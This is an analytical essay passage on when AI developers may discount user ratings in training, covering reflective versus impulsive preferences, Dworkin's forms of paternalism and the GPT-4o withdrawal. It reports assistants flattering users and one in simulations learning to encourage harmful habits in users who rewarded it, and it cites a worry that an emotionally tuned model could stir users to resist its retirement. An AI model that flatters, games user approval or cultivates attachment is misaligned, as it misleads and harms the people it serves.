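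A second view is that people's choices in the moment can conflict with what they want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The paper models a person as having an impulsive self, which takes whatever appeals next, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

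In the simplest version, each item on a platform is worth v to the reflective self until it has had enough, and consuming an item always costs W in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one regardless. On average, this gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

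net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × items per visit.

The first term counts the items the person wanted, and the second counts those consumed afterwards on impulse. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Platform | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Content stays worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Content is more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
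| Content is more tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't distinguish the cases in the second and third rows. In the last row, usage rises for a long time, then falls to zero when the user's reflective self decides that visits aren't worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues studied feeds of posts and videos, not ratings, but a thumbs-up given because a compliment pleased the user could mislead a developer in the same way.

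But nobody can observe the reflective self directly, so a developer who claims to serve it may be serving the developer's own idea of a sensible person. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that everything with impulsive appeal harms people, and they show how a platform could use a small amount of additional data to learn whether its own content does. Their argument is a reason to ask users again at a calmer moment, but it does little to justify deciding on their behalf.

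In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. Preferences come from people's values and reasons, they change over time, and some of them are harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than report what they would enjoy as users, and that a model can learn that standard from their ratings.

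For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the standard of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what a person wants and helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It puts the person's values ahead of a momentary request, and it considers other people, for instance by trying to dissuade someone who wants to harm another person out of anger. This standard rules out both flattery and trying to run the user's life. On this view, a developer who discounts a rating is only declining to treat one person's approval as the definition of a good answer, which doesn't overrule the user about how to live.

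But at present it is mostly the developer who writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to negotiate such norms, and they warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system tried to optimise everyone's preferences at once. Until such negotiation happens, user ratings are one of the few checks on a company's idea of good behaviour. Han and colleagues note that users define the heart signal, whereas researchers define most other training signals. They list this as a difficulty because it makes the signal's effects hard to interpret, but it also lets users tell the company things it didn't expect.

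### Which ratings can a developer fairly override?

Two of Dworkin's distinctions help to sort the cases. Weak paternalists think it can be right to interfere when people are mistaken about facts, but not when they have unusual values. They would restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he wanted to.

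Overriding a rating is easiest to defend when the user has made a false factual claim. Someone who wrongly believes a medicine is safe in pregnancy wants a safe medicine, and approves of the assistant's agreement only because of the mistake. An assistant that corrects the mistake is giving information, which Dworkin contrasts with paternalism. Even then, the developer has reason to discount the rating only as evidence about accuracy. If the user marked a correction down because it was condescending, that complaint is still worth keeping.

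Judging a risky plan involves both facts and values. A costing error in a business plan is a factual mistake, but a person who knows that most new restaurants fail may still want to open one. Following Mill's example, a developer could discount users' approval of replies that missed or hid the risk, and keep their approval of replies that explained the risk clearly and then helped with the plan. Discounting both would teach the assistant to keep arguing with adults who had already heard the warning.

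Developers have no gold label for a religious conviction and little standing to supply one. Suppose a user asks how to keep a fast and likes a reply that takes the faith's teaching for granted. Discounting that rating because the reply didn't question the teaching would interfere with the user's values, which only a strong paternalist would defend. But if the conviction includes a claim that a doctor can check, such as the claim that prayer can replace insulin, the developer has the same grounds to correct the feedback as for any other medical error, and can do so without judging the faith itself.

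Overriding a user's rating is hardest to defend when she is grieving and wants comfort. A user who writes that she misses her father may have made no claim that could be wrong. If she prefers consolation to advice, her rating is probably the best available evidence of what she needed. The exception is comfort that depends on an invented fact. An assistant can't know that nothing she could have done would have saved him, and if it says so, it acts like the physician who lied to the widow. The developer can discount her approval of that sentence without discounting her preference for kindness.

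A general liking for warmth is a taste, so people can't be mistaken about it in the way they can be about medicine. Developers still have a good reason to be careful about training on it, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warmer made more errors. That concern is about accuracy, so it gives developers a reason to look for ways to keep both warmth and accuracy. A developer who limits warmth to stop adults from becoming attached is acting much more paternalistically, and needs evidence that the attachment does harm.

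As Dworkin notes, Mill thought that people who want to interfere with a competent adult have to justify it, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. If a developer can identify minors, it can reasonably discount their approval more than that of adults. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in most of its markets to identify minors.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI badly misjudged what its users valued in August 2025. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost a working routine, and others described losing a source of support.

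Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised over the weekend to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he wrote that the company had "underestimated" how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that a post on Tuesday 12 August announced the model's return. The dates probably differ because Altman made the promise before OpenAI fulfilled it. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

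*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many of the complaints were about losing the choice. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" while claiming to know what the child wants. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% against 15%), but the difference in how often they expressed grief or betrayal was not statistically significant.

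These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag already support the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) has the same limit. It used a language model to classify 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Both studies are good evidence of why some people objected, but they can't show how many users did.

The protests can also be read as a warning about the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to fight its withdrawal. If so, the model partly created users' preference for it, and a developer who simply followed that preference would be rewarding whatever produced it.

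This concern is serious, but it doesn't apply to the people who had lost a working tool, and people can also become attached to a model because it really helps them. The protesters weren't asking for the flattering April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. Some of what they missed may still have been excessive agreement, and the posts don't show how much was that rather than warmth or creativity. The complaint about notice and choice is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for them and Altman accepted it.

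The model's return was temporary. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that it did. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It said its newer models had better personality and creative skills, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had begun building their own versions before the deadline.

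The 0.1% figure makes the decision easier to understand, but it is weak evidence of what users would choose without OpenAI's restrictions, and it probably understates the preference for GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so if the percentage covers all users, most of them couldn't have chosen it. Subscribers would also have had to select it instead of accepting the default. And from September 2025, as Wu recounts, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model whatever the user had selected, which made GPT-4o less useful to the people who wanted it for support.

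### Whose feedback does a filter remove?

A filter on emotional conversations would remove ratings from the same people who objected to losing GPT-4o for emotional reasons. Some users talk to an assistant about beliefs, quarrels and feelings more than others do, so a rule that treats every conversation alike can still remove a larger share of some groups' feedback.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of rated conversations come from people who use the assistant mainly for support. Belief-laden conversations make up 40% of theirs and 10% of everyone else's. The detector from the earlier example catches 80% of belief-laden conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Filtering out the flagged conversations removes 38% of the first group's ratings and 17% of everyone else's, which cuts the first group's share of the data from 10% to 7.7%. If the detector also misclassifies this group's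 expressive style as a plea for validation, and so wrongly flags 30% of their other conversations, the filter removes half of their ratings.

The loss matters most for questions these users know more about than anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when annotators judge harm, it can be better to favour the people it would affect, partly because they tend to be better informed about it. Similarly, bereaved people tend to know better than others what consoles them, and believers which phrases insult their faith. A filter on belief-laden conversations would leave such questions to annotators who may have no experience of bereavement or religious belief.

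But keeping all the ratings can also harm users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. It learned this from those users' own ratings, so a developer who kept the ratings unchanged out of respect for the users would have left the most vulnerable people worst off.

A developer can at least measure the effect by comparing removal rates across languages, countries and kinds of use. Language is usually easy to identify, but comparing rates by religion or health would mean inferring sensitive facts about people, and many users would object to that more than to the filter. The developer could instead recruit volunteers from the groups most likely to be affected, run the filter on their conversations with their permission, and ask them which removals seem wrong.

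### Giving users more say

Personal settings remove some of the conflict, because a setting changes the assistant only for the person who chooses it. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. By the time it retired GPT-4o, ChatGPT offered base styles such as Friendly and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A user who wants a cheerful assistant can now select one, so the developer has less need to train on approval of tone.

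Settings are only a partial solution, because many people never change a default. Employers get more members in a pension plan when they enrol staff unless they opt out, and the developer's default likewise still governs most conversations. A warm setting may also make the assistant less accurate, as instructions to be warm did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. A setting that made the assistant agree with everything would bring back the original problem. The user would have consented, so one of Dworkin's conditions would no longer be met, but consent in advance to hear only praise doesn't cover a dangerous mistake that the user hasn't yet made.

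The opposite setting is easier to defend. A user could ask in advance to hear about mistakes even when it is unwelcome, much as people accept seat-belt laws because they know they neglect future risks. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored truthful replies higher when an added message from the user asked for honesty, so a developer could plausibly build such a request into both training and use. If the user later marked down a correction, a developer who discounted that rating would be following one of the user's wishes over another.

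Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Defenders of nudges accept that a method is suspect if it would stop working once people knew about it. Discounting approval of factual errors passes this test because it still works after a company announces it. The company could tell users, in one sentence beside the rating button, that their rating will affect style but that experts or checks decide accuracy. A company that would be embarrassed to print that sentence should reconsider the rule. Platformer argues that AI labs should give users control where they can and transparency where they can't. After the August protests, OpenAI agreed to show which model was answering.

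The later switching of sensitive conversations shows why it matters where a practice is disclosed. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would send some of these conversations to a reasoning model regardless of the user's selection, and the head of ChatGPT was still confirming the practice on X on 27 September. A general announcement reaches few of the people it concerns, and a user in distress is unlikely to have read it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a period when both models are available. A developer could introduce a new rule for ratings in the same way.

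Representative panels address the complaint that developers write the standards alone. In its post on the rollback, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour but did not describe a method. Panels would be more useful for setting rules than for grading replies, since even trained annotators often disagree about whether a reply endorses the user. A panel could decide, for example, whether users' approval of religious answers should carry full weight in training.

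However, majorities can be wrong about minorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving a veto to people with a special claim, or giving the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. Under a veto, for example, writers could block the use of their copyrighted stories even if most users would enjoy them. Either rule would protect a small religious group from a panel that found its beliefs odd, but it would also let a determined group block a sensible correction.

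The remaining option is to rely on users' later judgement. This fits the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that systems should serve people's reflective preferences, and also a principle that Dworkin discusses, that interference is justified if people would agree to it with suitable knowledge. But time alone may not supply that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that preferences adapt to circumstances, including addictive or oppressive ones. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an approving assistant left people surer that they were right, so its advice may still influence how a user judges that advice a week later.

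A fairer test would give the user the missing fact and ask again. In the business-plan example, the developer would show the user the costing error, then ask which reply they would rather have received. If the user now prefers the correction, their own informed judgment justifies discounting the first rating. If the user still prefers the praise, the developer can no longer attribute that preference to not knowing about the error. It could respect the preference in that user's settings and still decline to train the shared model on it, because other people with costing errors in their plans haven't made the same choice.
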